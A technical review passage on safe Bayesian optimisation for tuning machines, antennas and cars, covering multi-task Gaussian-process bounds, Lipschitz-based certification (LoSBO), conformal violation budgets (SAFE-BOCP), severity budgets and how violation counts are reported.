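*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2023) extends the bound that Capone and colleagues derived for unknown lengthscales to an unknown correlation matrix, so the method doesn't rely on a single estimate of the matrix. The hyperprior is now on the matrix, and one shape parameter controls whether it gives more weight to high or low correlations. The algorithm samples the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method when a distribution has no usable formula. From the samples it finds two matrices, Σ′ and Σ″, that bound a region containing 1 − δ of the posterior. It then computes the standard deviation with Σ′ and multiplies it by a factor γ large enough to cover every matrix in the region.

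The factor γ² is the largest eigenvalue of Σ′⁻¹Σ″. For two systems whose correlation lies between a and b, the widened variance at a gain tested only in the simulator is ν(1 − a)(1 + b). If the correlation could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, this is 0.95ν, so the simulator barely narrows the interval. For a range of 0.8 to 0.95, it is 0.39ν. Under this bound, the simulator helps much only when the data or the hyperprior already restrict the correlation to high values.

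As in the bound for lengthscales, a second term covers the error in the posterior mean. If β is a multiplier that would be valid for a known correlation, the full multiplier is

γβ + 2λ‖y‖/τ,

where λ is a second factor of the same kind, never below 1, and ‖y‖ runs over the readings from all systems. With one reading of 1.5 on each of two systems and τ = 0.1, the second term is at least 42, and every further simulator run increases it.

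Lübsen and colleagues set λ to zero in their tests, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm they tested. They argue that the theorem guarantees safety for all the systems, while only the real one has to be safe. That is a good reason to look for a smaller term, but not to drop it, because the mean for the real system is still uncertain. In the example with a simulated margin of 1.5, that mean rises from 0.75 to 1.35 as ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

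### Tests on a laser synchronisation system

The tests simulated the system that synchronises lasers at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The search tuned the proportional and integral gains of a chain of controllers to reduce the timing error, which also had to stay below a limit. One simulation stood in for the real system. Two others, with altered models of the disturbances from vibration, temperature and humidity, served as its simulators. Each evaluation of the "real" system came with 15 simulator runs.

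Lübsen and colleagues varied the error in the simulators for a chain of two lasers and averaged 20 runs at each error level. The search found the optimum at every level but needed more evaluations as the simulators got worse. With five lasers and simulator parameters off by up to 10%, the search reached better settings in fewer evaluations than either a single-task safe search or an earlier line-search method. It took about twice as much computing time per step as an ordinary multi-task search.

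For these results, the paper plots the best value found and does not count violations. Safety was also partly built in, because the researchers had tuned the other hyperparameters until the single-task search was safe on this system.

The simulators in these tests had the right physics but slightly wrong parameter values, so they were about equally accurate over the whole range. A simulator of the machine axis that treats the frame as rigid would be accurate at low gains and badly wrong at the resonance. The statistical model assumes the same correlation between simulator and machine at all settings, so agreement at low gains would raise the estimated correlation everywhere. The range of plausible correlations would then narrow around a value that does not hold at the resonance, where the danger is.

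The approach has since been tried at the real facility. Schütte (2025) reports in the slides *Sub-FS Reference Timing* that Lübsen ran a multi-task search on eight controller gains of the XFEL's synchronisation system. Tuning by rules of thumb had given a timing error of about 1.5 femtoseconds over a round trip of more than 7 km, and the search cut this to 0.75. The slides mark the result as unpublished and do not mention a safety constraint, so it is evidence only for the speed and quality of multi-task tuning.

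### Antennas that borrow each other's data

In a mobile network, each antenna is a separate tuning problem, and one evaluation can take a day. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (CoSBO) starts the search on a new antenna with data from a similar one, called its collaborator. The search maximises a measure of service, such as average user throughput, while keeping enough users above a minimum signal strength.

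The new antenna has no data on the parameter to be tuned, say its tilt, so CoSBO compares antennas on a different parameter, such as beamwidth, for which all of them already have models. It picks the antenna most correlated with the new one and takes ten predicted points from that antenna's GP for tilt. It adds these to the new antenna's GP as if they were observations, then runs SafeOpt as usual.

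To make borrowed points count for less, CoSBO gives the GP an extra input, which is 1 for the antenna's own evaluations and the measured correlation for borrowed ones. The GP treats the gap between the two numbers as a distance, which can discount borrowed points less than the measured correlation suggests. If this input has the same squared-exponential kernel and lengthscale of 1 as the tilt, a collaborator with a measured correlation of 0.15 gets a correlation of 0.70 in the model. At a lengthscale of 4, it gets 0.98.

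The tests used ten starting points in each of 15 simulated networks, made from five city maps and three traffic levels. With the best collaborators, CoSBO reached the best tilt about seven evaluations earlier than SafeOpt, which would save a week in a live network. For beamwidth, the two methods' results overlapped, though CoSBO had a small early lead. With the worst collaborators, whose correlations averaged 0.39 for beamwidth and 0.15 for tilt, CoSBO was about as fast as SafeOpt.

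The last result shows that a poor collaborator does not slow the search, but not whether the search stays safe, because the paper does not count violations. In one of the paper's examples, the borrowed points create three separate safe regions before the antenna has explored any of them. If the collaborator were wrong about one of these regions, the first evaluation there could cut off users.

Correlation is also an incomplete measure of whether borrowing is safe. If one antenna covers 20% fewer users than another at every tilt, their correlation is still 1, but their safe sets differ. The tests avoided most of this problem by rescaling every function to run from 0 to 1 using its true minimum and maximum, which nobody would know in a live network. The paper proposes a minimum correlation for collaborators as future work. That would exclude the worst collaborators but would not detect a constant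 difference such as the 20% gap above.

They also repeated the tests with a lengthscale of 4 instead of 1. The longer lengthscale suited tilt, whose functions are smooth, but slightly hurt the results for beamwidth, whose functions vary more. They acknowledge that it adds a risk of unsafe evaluations. It may also increase the trust in borrowed points, so the risk from relying on those points can grow at the same time.

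### Simulators as prior means

A simpler way to use a simulator is to take its output as the prior mean and let a GP model the difference between simulator and machine:

g(x) = simulated margin at x + residual(x).

The residual has mean zero and its own lengthscale and variance. Stenger and colleagues advise building a simulator into the GP like this only if it runs quickly. For slow simulators, they suggest multi-fidelity methods, in which the algorithm also decides when a simulator run is worth the time it takes.

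The two models are closely related. Once the engineer knows the simulated margin everywhere, a multi-task GP is the same as a single-task GP with ρ times that margin as its mean and a variance of ν(1 − ρ²). The factor ρ pulls the mean towards zero, the safety limit, whereas the residual model uses the simulated margin itself as its mean.

The standard deviation of the residual is then the main safety setting. If it is 0.3 and β = 2, every gain with a simulated margin above 0.6 counts as safe before the first real test. If the simulator with the rigid frame predicted a margin of 1.2 at a gain of 0.65, which is in the middle of the real resonance, the search would certify that gain at once. A test at the factory gain would not help, because the simulator is accurate at that gain. The racing car described earlier exceeded its wheel-slip limit for a similar reason, although its optimistic prior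 mean came from manual driving.

Comparing the simulator with the machine at gains already known to be safe can reveal a constant error, but it tends to make the residual look small. An engineer who doubts the simulator can set the constraint's prior mean to the simulated margin or zero, whichever is lower. Predicted dangers then make the search more cautious, and predicted safety has no effect. The simulator can still supply the full prior mean for the objective, where an error only slows the search.

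Data from a related robot or machine can be used in the same formula, with a GP model of the other machine replacing the simulator. If those data come from a safe search, they stop near the edge of the other machine's safe set, and the behaviour of both machines remains uncertain beyond it. A simulator, by contrast, predicts with low uncertainty everywhere, including where its physics is wrong.

### Reaching separate safe regions

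SafeOpt cannot cross the resonance on the machine axis to reach the quiet gains above 0.70. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) prove a similar general limit for single-task GPs in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*. With the usual kernels and a prior mean of zero, no setting far enough from every reading can pass the safety test. In their example, with ten readings, a Matérn 5/2 kernel, a lengthscale of 0.126 and β = 2, no setting more than 0.56 from every reading can pass, so the second safe region, more than 0.7 away, could not be reached.

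Readings from another system can lie on the far side of the gap. If ρ = 0.9 and a simulator gives a margin of 1.5 at a gain of 0.80, the pessimistic bound for the real axis at that gain is 0.48, even with no real tests nearby. The search can therefore jump there directly.

Li and colleagues tested this with both the source-plus-residual model and a more flexible multi-task GP with two shared kernels. Their searches used the same safety test but were for active learning, which tries to model the objective accurately across the safe region instead of finding its maximum. The first three columns of results give the average number of separate safe regions each method visited, and the others give the share of unsafe evaluations.

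| Method | 1-D GP | 2-D GP | Branin | Unsafe, 2-D GP | Unsafe, Hartmann | Unsafe, engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source plus residual | 1.79 | 2.77 | 2 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Flexible multi-task GP | 1.78 | 2.68 | 2 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Meta-learned prior | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1 | 9.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |
| Single-task GP | 1 | 1.29 | 1 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

With transfer, the search found the extra regions with little loss of safety. On the engine data, recorded from two related engines with a temperature limit, the flexible model was overconfident at first, which the paper attributes to too many hyperparameters for the data. The residual model was also much faster because it fits the source first and reuses that part of the calculation. Refitting it on the engine data took 19 seconds, against more than an hour for the flexible model.

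The meta-learned prior, built with the method of Rothfuss and colleagues, did far worse than in their own tests, where it caused no violations. Li and colleagues gave it only one earlier task, which is not enough to show how tasks differ. The result supports using a multi-task GP when there is only one source and shows how unsafe a meta-learned prior can become outside the conditions it was designed for.

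The tests of separate regions favoured transfer because Li and colleagues kept only problems in which at least two safe regions of the target overlapped with safe regions of the source. This selection made it rare for a source to show a safe region where the target had none, or only a much smaller one. They do discuss a source with no correlation to the target. In that case, a model that can ignore the source may do as well as a single-task GP, while one that cannot may fit badly. The residual model cannot ignore the source, because it always adds the whole source function to its prediction.

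A source that is right near the seed but wrong beyond the gap is more dangerous than an unrelated one, because the early readings agree with it. Falling safety margins usually give some warning when a search expands outwards step by step, but not when it jumps across the gap, because the first evaluation on the far side is also the first test of the source there.

An engineer can allow transfer but forbid such jumps by capping the correlation. If no simulated margin exceeds 1.5, then with ν = 1 and β = 2 any cap below 0.8 ensures that no gain is certified from simulator data alone. Simulator data can still lengthen the steps around gains that have passed a test on the real machine. Raising the cap makes sense only where a failed test on the far side would be tolerable, or where the engineer can stop the test in time.

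## Can safety be guaranteed without trusting the prior?

Capping the correlation limits which settings can be certified as safe from borrowed data, but the search still relies on the GP to determine which settings it may test. LoSBO and SAFE-BOCP remove that reliance. LoSBO certifies settings using a limit on how steeply the margin can fall and a limit on the noise. SAFE-BOCP counts violations as they occur and returns the search to its seed when there have been too many.

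### Limits on slope and noise

Fiedler and colleagues designed LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) for engineers who cannot bound the RKHS norm. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L for g and a limit E on the measurement error. Suppose a test at a setting x′ returns the reading y. The reading is too high by at most E, so the true margin at x′ is at least y − E. Between x′ and another setting x, the margin falls by at most L·d(x, x′). Therefore

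g(x) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′),

and the algorithm certifies x when the right-hand side is at least zero. One test thus certifies every setting within a distance of (y − E)/L. Because the search starts from a safe seed and tests only certified settings, every evaluation is safe. The guarantee has no failure probability δ, so a violation is impossible if L and E are correct.

On the machine axis, the factory gain of 0.30 gave a margin of 1.5. If the margin changes by at most 10 per unit of gain and no reading is wrong by more than 0.2, the test certifies gains within (1.5 − 0.2)/10 = 0.13 of the factory setting, so up to 0.43. A reading of 1.2 at 0.43 then raises the limit to 0.53, and a reading of 0.7 at 0.53 raises it to 0.58. The steps shrink to zero as the readings approach 0.2. The GP with β = 2 reached 0.43 and 0.53 from the same readings, but only because its lengthscale suited the machine.

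The rest of the algorithm is SafeOpt, so the GP only helps choose which certified setting to test next. The engineer can therefore change or re-estimate the kernel, its hyperparameters and β at any time without affecting safety.

The argument also works under weaker conditions. Only readings that are too high can do harm, so E needs to limit only how far a reading exceeds the true value, and it can be larger at settings with more noise. L needs to limit how fast the margin falls only where the margin is positive, because that is enough to keep it from dropping below zero within the certified distance. The RKHS norm, by contrast, depends on the whole function, including its unsafe part.

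Gaussian noise is unbounded, so if E is three standard deviations, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of 30 readings is too high by more than E. LoSBO also uses each reading separately, so repeating a test does not average out the noise as it would in a GP.

Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the noise limit where false alarms would cause serious problems. If E equals the limit, the search may test a setting whose true margin is close to zero, and noise could make the reading negative and trigger an emergency stop even though the setting is safe. Doubling E keeps the true margin at every newly certified setting at least as large as the noise limit, which rules out negative readings there.

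### Tests against Real-β-SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues also ran LoSBO in their test of Real-β-SafeOpt, the version of SafeOpt with a theoretically valid β. They ran LoSBO on the same functions with the same Lipschitz constants, using β = 2 to guide its search.

LoSBO had no violations in a million runs. Its final performance was 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the true norm, and 0.018% of its runs never started, compared with 30.4% for Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues attribute the better performance to the optimistic β, which speeds up LoSBO's search but would make SafeOpt unsafe.

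Part of the gap probably comes from the set-up. According to the paper, both models used a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the largest actual error. With the true norm, this puts the pessimistic bound of Real-β-SafeOpt at the seed about 1.0 below the estimate. A noise standard deviation of 0.01 would have reduced that margin to about 0.15. LoSBO subtracted only 0.02 from each reading.

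The lengthscale that was four times too long, which had made Real-β-SafeOpt unsafe, also reduced its performance more than it reduced LoSBO's. LoSBO's safety guarantee still held. A lengthscale a fifth of the true one hurt the performance of both algorithms more than the long one did. The researchers always computed L from the true function, which nobody could do on a real machine, so they did not test the effect of a wrong L.

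There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best reachable setting. SafeOpt's proof depends on the GP's bounds also defining the safe set, so it does not apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, although they saw no such case.

### More parameters

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a grid, which becomes impractical above about three parameters. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant from the same paper, can avoid the grid because LoSBO's safe set has a simple shape, with each test showing that a ball of radius (y − E)/L around the tested setting is safe. The algorithm drops the expanders and maximises the GP-UCB score within each ball by a local search from several starting points, then tests the best setting found.

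On 100 one-dimensional functions, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also ran LoS-GP-UCB on standard test functions with two and six parameters and on a Gaussian bump with ten parameters, but compared it there only with random search. These tests provide little evidence of how it compares with other safe methods in many dimensions.

The certified balls also cover very little of a large search space. With six parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1, a ball of radius 0.13 fills 0.0025% of the space, so 100 tests certify at most 0.25% of it. In practice, the algorithm improves on the seed locally instead of exploring the whole space.

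### Tuning a car's steering

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) extends LoSBO to several constraints and uses it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving test car. Its algorithm, MCLoSBO, gives each constraint its own L and E, and certifies a setting only if it passes for every constraint. The printed formula for the safe set needs correcting before use, because it measures distance from any setting already certified instead of from the tested one. The proof uses the correct distance.

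The controller had three free parameters, and the objective combined the average and largest tracking errors over a lap. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. It also had to keep its yaw rate, the speed at which it turns, below 0.2 radians per second after a virtual 1-metre disturbance on a straight. The second constraint excluded controllers that cornered well but oscillated on straights.

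In simulation, the researchers tuned one, two and three parameters, with 100 runs per experiment. Neither MCLoSBO nor the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt with suitable hyperparameters violated a constraint, so the study does not show that MCLoSBO is safer. The standard versions also performed about equally well.

A version of MCLoSBO that chose the next setting while the car was still driving the current lap did better with two and three parameters. It used the GP's prediction as a placeholder for the unfinished lap, but used only finished laps to certify settings as safe. Re-estimating the hyperparameters during the search caused no violations here, although Menn and colleagues note that it had led to violations in two earlier applications of SafeOpt. It made the results more variable and improved them slightly in only one case.

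On the real car, an Opel Astra, MCLoSBO tuned one parameter in 15 iterations and improved the objective by 70%. It then tuned all three parameters in 13 iterations and improved the objective by 28% from that run's starting point. Neither run violated a constraint. A communication fault sent some false readings to the optimiser, and Menn and colleagues describe the method as robust to them. But the guarantee does not cover such faults, because a reading that is too high by more than E can lead the method to certify a dangerous setting as safe.

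### Is L easier to know than an RKHS norm?

A slope limit is a weaker assumption than a norm bound. For a squared-exponential kernel, a norm bound B implies the slope limit L = B√ν/l given earlier. For example, B = 2.5, ν = 1 and l = 0.2 give L = 12.5. The reverse does not hold, because a function with a gentle slope can have an infinite norm.

Engineers can also discuss what a slope means, which is how much the margin changes when a gain changes by a given amount. In their 2025 summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations and judging it case by case. In the published version of their 2024 paper, they add that L does not depend on the GP, so a wrong kernel cannot make it wrong. They also concede that engineers rarely know the exact constant and that a very conservative value slows exploration.

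L is hard to choose because it must be at least as large as the steepest slope in the safe region, which is often in a part nobody has measured. Suppose the margin on the machine axis stays at 1.5 up to a gain of 0.55, then falls to zero at 0.62, so L must be at least 21.4. With L = 22, the search needs five steps to get from 0.30 to 0.55. With L = 10, it reaches 0.56 in two steps, and a test there certifies gains up to 0.67, inside the resonance. The readings at 0.30 and 0.43 would both be 1.5, so they would not reveal that L was too low.

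Estimating L during the search therefore has the same weakness as estimating a lengthscale, and Fiedler and colleagues reject it when safety is a hard requirement. A simulator can supply L only if it models the steep part correctly, and the rigid-frame simulator would not.

Menn and colleagues also had to rely on judgement. In simulation, with three parameters scaled from 0 to 1, they used L = 10 for the path error and L = 3 for the yaw rate. On the car, they kept L = 10 for the path error but halved the yaw-rate value to 1.5, citing expert knowledge and the simulations. LoSBO thus replaces a number engineers cannot interpret with one they can, although they may still choose the wrong value.

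### Widening the intervals after a violation

If some violations are tolerable, an algorithm can do without knowledge of g altogether. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use a technique that adjusts a model's intervals according to how often they have led to errors. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, takes a planned number of evaluations T and a permitted violation rate α. It runs SafeOpt but keeps a score Δ, which sets β for the constraint model. After each evaluation it updates the score:

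Δ ← Δ + η(err − a).

Here err is 1 after a violation and 0 after a safe evaluation, and η is a step size. The algorithm then chooses β so that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −β and β with probability Δ. A Δ of 0.95 gives β = 1.96, and a Δ of zero or less gives β = 0. When Δ is 1 or more, β is infinite and the safe set shrinks to the seed.

The constant a is slightly below α and approaches it in long runs:

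a = (αT − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1),

where Δ₁, the starting score, is below 1. For T = 50, α = 0.1, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0.95, a is 0.081. Each violation then raises the score by 1.84, and each safe evaluation lowers it by 0.16.

### Why the rate stays below the target

The proof is short. Suppose the last violation happens at evaluation s. The score must be below 1 at that point, because otherwise the algorithm would be testing the seed. If v violations came before it, adding up the updates gives

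Δ₁ + η(v − a(s − 1)) < 1, so v < a(s − 1) + (1 − Δ₁)/η.

Since s ≤ T, the total number of violations, including the last, is less than 1 + a(T − 1) + (1 − Δ₁)/η. The formula for a makes this bound equal to αT, so the violation rate over the run is below α.

The proof does not depend on g, the kernel or the GP, so the guarantee would hold even if the algorithm chose settings at random whenever the score was below 1. The guarantee does require a safe seed and a way to recognise each violation before the next test.

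The proof also fails if a is negative, so the budget has to allow at least one violation. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any target above zero, but a single violation in a run of 50 gives a rate of 2%, which would exceed a target of 1%.

Noise in the readings can make an unsafe evaluation look safe, so the algorithm counts a violation whenever a reading falls below a positive threshold. The threshold is set so that, with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm misses no real violation in the whole run. For 25 evaluations, δ = 0.1 and Gaussian noise, it is 2.6 times the standard deviation of the noise. This version still needs an assumption about the noise, because the engineer has to know how large the noise can be or estimate it from samples.

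### A permitted rate of violations

The guarantee limits how often violations happen but does not prevent them. In the example with T = 50 and α = 0.1, it permits four violations, which could mean four ruined bearings. A violation also counts the same however far the margin falls below zero.

The algorithm also tends to use up its budget, because every safe evaluation narrows the intervals. The table shows the example over a series of safe evaluations.

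| Safe evaluations so far | Δ | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 6 | −0.02 | 0 |

At β = 0, the safe set contains every setting with a predicted margin of zero or more. After a single positive reading on the machine axis, a GP with a prior mean of zero and a squared-exponential kernel predicts a positive margin everywhere, so the safe set would include even the resonance. The score also keeps falling while the search is safe. After 30 safe evaluations, it would take three violations in a row to raise β above zero again.

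An engineer can avoid this by keeping β at or above 2, for example. The guarantee still holds because the proof places no condition on β while the score is below 1. The search would then violate the constraint only where the prior was wrong enough to make an ordinary safe search violate it too.

### Tests of SAFE-BOCP

Zhang and colleagues first used a one-parameter constraint with a known norm and a true lengthscale of 0.9. They gave the models a lengthscale of either 0.9 or 2.7 and ran 1,000 experiments with noiseless constraint readings. With the wrong lengthscale and a target violation rate of 30%, SafeOpt exceeded the target for much of the 50-evaluation run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below the target throughout and reached 97.5% of the best objective value by evaluation 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%.

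With a correct prior and 20 evaluations, SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% of the best value under a target of 10%, which allows at most one violation per run. SafeOpt reached about 83% without any violations, so permitting violations gained little.

When the constraint readings were noisy and the lengthscale was wrong, SAFE-BOCP's safety guarantee held at every noise level. SafeOpt met the same requirement only when the noise was large, because its formula for β gives wider confidence intervals at high noise.

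The method suits film recommendation better than machine tuning, because a bad film suggestion does little damage. In a test with 10 users and 100 recommendations each, a film counted as unsafe if the user had rated it below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended some unsafe films despite its target of zero. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films within each target. SAFE-BOCP also met its target on a simulated chemical reactor with two parameters, where SafeOpt again met its target only at high noise.

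### Safety relative to a baseline

SAFE-BOCP has to observe whether each evaluation was safe. That is impossible if safety means doing no worse than an alternative that nobody tried. In a drug trial, for example, doctors may want each patient to do at least as well as under standard care, but they can't see how a patient given the new drug would have done under standard care.

Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, replace the missing outcome with a cautious estimate. They train a predictor on part of the earlier data from standard care and measure its errors on the rest. From these errors they calculate an upper limit U that the standard-care outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. If Y is the observed outcome and ω the permitted loss, the constraint becomes

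g = Y − U + ω ≥ 0.

SAFE-BOCP then runs on this constraint with a stricter target, (α − ε)/(1 − ε), to leave room for violations that the estimate misses. With α = 5% and ε = 1%, the target is about 4%. With four estimated quantities at 1% each, it falls to about 1%.

This again requires the assumption that the earlier patients resemble the new ones, or differ in a known way that the method can correct by reweighting the earlier data. The guarantee is also weaker, because the limit U holds only on average over patients.

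Avery and colleagues tested the method on film ratings, the reactor simulator and synthetic functions, with a target violation rate of 10% and 10 random seeds per experiment. The violation rate stayed below the target. Most of the violations the algorithm counted were not real, because U is deliberately high. When the permitted loss was small, the search often fell back on standard care. When the weights were wrong, the upper limit no longer had its stated reliability. The researchers warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

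### What a bad prior still costs

Under LoSBO, a bad prior slows the search or worsens its result. If the lengthscale is too short, the GP remains uncertain between settings it has already tested, and the search uses evaluations to fill these gaps. If it is too long, the GP's predictions may wrongly rule out the best setting or fail to show that a test at the edge would extend the safe set. The engineer can correct either error during the search by changing the lengthscale or raising β.

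LoSBO also gives up some of the benefit of a good prior. With the meta-learned prior in the earlier example, a single test at 0.30 was enough to certify a gain of 0.50. With L = 22 and readings of 1.5, LoSBO needs four steps to certify the same gain, however accurate the GP is.

Under SAFE-BOCP, a bad prior can use up the violation budget early. In the example with 50 evaluations, suppose the prior is so overconfident that every test outside the seed is a violation. The first violation raises the score from 0.95 to 2.79, and the algorithm then has to repeat the factory gain, which the engineer already knew was safe, 12 times before the score falls below 1. In total, it makes four unsafe evaluations, at tests 1, 14, 26 and 38, and uses the other 46 to repeat the factory gain.

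During the first of these pauses, the engineer can refit the GP without losing the guarantee, using data that now include an unsafe reading.

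## How are unsafe evaluations counted and weighed against speed?

LoSBO is designed to avoid all safety violations, while SAFE-BOCP allows a preset fraction of evaluations to be unsafe, so any comparison between them depends on how much a violation matters. Researchers use several measures of safety and speed, and which prior is better can depend on the measure.

### Measures that disagree

The strictest safety measure is whether a run included any unsafe evaluation. Other measures are the share of evaluations that were unsafe, the lowest value of g, and the summed severity, which is the total amount by which g fell below zero across the unsafe evaluations.

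The usual measure of speed is the regret of the recommended setting, often called simple regret. Cumulative regret adds up f⋆ − f(x) over every setting tested. Stenger and colleagues recommend simple regret when only the final setting matters, and cumulative regret when the machine is tuned during production.

Suppose the margin of a new machine axis falls linearly from 1.5 at a gain of 0.30 to zero at 0.60. Tracking is best at 0.55 and worsens by 2 units for every 0.1 the gain moves in either direction. An engineer runs five tests with each of two priors. Prior A leads to tests at 0.30, 0.90, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.55, and prior B to tests at 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.61. The engineer recommends the best safe gain tested, which is 0.55 with prior A and 0.50 with prior B.

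| Measure | Prior A | Prior B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation in the run | yes | yes | neither |
| Share of unsafe evaluations | 20% | 40% | A |
| Worst margin | −1.5 | −0.1 | B |
| Summed severity | 1.5 | 0.15 | B |
| Simple regret | 0 | 1 | A |
| Cumulative regret | 13.6 | 10.6 | B |

If a paper reported only the share of unsafe evaluations and the simple regret, prior A would look better, even though its one violation is the most likely to wreck a bearing.

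Cumulative regret is especially hard to keep low in a safe search. Losalka and Scarlett (2024) point out in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* that expanding the safe set may require testing many poor settings. This matters in a drug trial, where each test is a patient's treatment. They assume that g changes in only one direction as one variable, such as the dose of one drug, increases. Their algorithm can then keep cumulative regret low by skipping any expansion that could not lead to a better value of f. They also assume that the lowest dose is always safe, so they can measure regret against the best safe setting overall instead of the best one reachable from a seed.

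### What a count of zero proves

Many papers report no violations at all. If the chance of a violation in each run is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives a 95% upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all without a violation | Upper limit on the chance per run |
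|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) reports a violation rate of 0.000 ± 0.000 over five trials and concludes that its safe sets consistently prevent unsafe evaluations. But five trials without a violation cannot rule out a violation in as many as 45% of runs. The ± 0.000 adds no certainty, because five zeros always have a standard deviation of zero.

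For more than about 30 runs, 3/n approximates the limit well. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives this rule and also advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm. In a simulator, researchers can check the true g at every setting tested, but on hardware they have only noisy readings, and a sensor may miss a brief vibration.

In the formula, n is the number of runs. Thirty safe tests in one search count as one run, because each test depends on the earlier ones. The two searches on the test car described earlier give a limit of 78% at best.

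Runs on the same task with different random seeds are not independent samples of tasks. In the experiment by Fiedler and colleagues with β = 2, the confidence intervals failed on an average of 27% of data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, which implies a correlation of about 0.76 between failures on two data sets for the same function. At that correlation, five seeds on each of four functions, the minimum in SaMBO's tests, give about as much information as five independent runs. After 20 runs with no unsafe evaluations, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe runs would therefore be closer to 45% than to 14%.

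Many seeds on one function are still a fair test of the frequentist guarantee for that function. Checking the Bayesian guarantee requires new tasks.

A theorem with δ = 0.01 limits the probability of a violation to 1% per run, provided its assumptions about g and the noise are true. Confirming that limit by experiment with 95% confidence, without relying on those assumptions, takes 299 independent runs with no violations. Hardware studies use far fewer runs, and their results apply only to tasks like those tested.

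### A fixed number of failures

If the engineer can tolerate a few violations, the search can use them to learn faster. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) allows B failures in T evaluations. Its algorithm, XsF, doesn't need a safe seed and can jump to a safe region separate from the one it knows. On the machine axis, it could test a gain of 0.75, beyond the resonance, which SafeOpt would never do from a seed of 0.30.

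XsF controls its risk through a required probability of safety, ρ, which starts at 10% and moves between 1% and 99%. When ρ is above 50%, XsF considers only settings whose probability of being safe is at least ρ. When ρ is lower, it multiplies each setting's usefulness by its probability of being safe and tests the setting with the highest product.

After each test, the algorithm updates z, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to ρ. If the budget has b failures and t tests left, z moves a fraction b/(2t) of the way towards its riskiest value, which is 5% for 10 failures and 100 tests. After a failure, z also moves 1/b of the way towards its safest value, so a failure that leaves one more in the budget makes the search cautious almost at once.

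Once the budget is used up, ρ stays at 99%, so more failures can still occur. If each of 50 further tests had exactly a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one more failure would be 39%.

Marco and colleagues compared XsF with two constrained methods, EIC and PESC, allowing each method 10 failures and 100 evaluations. EIC and PESC did not account for the failure budget, but had to stop when it ran out.

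| Method | Regret, six parameters | Safe share | Regret, ten parameters | Safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIC | 0.33 | 68% | 0.75 | 15% |
| PESC | 0.14 | 61% | 0.74 | 16% |
| XsF | 0.09 | 90% | 0.70 | 28% |

The safe share is the number of safe evaluations divided by the planned 100, even if the run stopped early. A run that completed all 100 evaluations within its budget of ten failures would therefore score at least 90%. With ten parameters, XsF averaged only 28 safe evaluations, so its runs must typically have stopped early or exceeded the failure budget. The comparison also includes no safe method, so it doesn't show how much allowing ten failures sped up the search.

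### A budget for severity

Counting failures makes sense when each one does about the same harm, such as breaking a drill bit. Running a compressor slightly too hot for a short time does little harm, but running it far too hot can destroy its motor's insulation. Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) therefore set a budget for the total violation cost in *VABO*. In their tests, a violation that takes g down to −s has a violation cost of s². By this measure, prior A's single violation in the example above scores 2.25, and prior B's two violations total 0.0125.

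At each step, VABO considers only settings whose violation cost will, with high probability, stay within the remaining budget. If the cost is the square of the violation and the whole budget is available, this is an ordinary safety test with the limit lowered from zero to minus the square root of the budget. In the first worked example on the machine axis, one reading of 1.5 at the factory gain certified gains up to 0.43. With a budget of 1 and the same β of 2, the search could go up to 0.54. As violations use up the budget, the limit rises back towards zero.

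If εₜ is the permitted chance of overspending at step t, the whole run stays within budget with probability at least

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_T).

To have a 95% probability that all 30 evaluations are safe, the allowed probability ε of an unsafe evaluation at each step can be about 0.17%. These probabilities are calculated from the GP, so the guarantee holds only if the prior is correct, as in ordinary safe search.

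Xu and colleagues tested VABO on a detailed simulation of a vapour compression system, the kind used in air conditioners. The search tuned a valve and two fan speeds to save power while keeping the temperature of the refrigerant leaving the compressor below 331 kelvin. With a violation budget of 10, enough to exceed the limit once by about 3.2 kelvin, VABO cut power use by about 9% in 20 steps compared with the best initial setting. It was much faster than safe optimisation and slightly faster than a constrained method whose violations totalled more than ten times the same budget.

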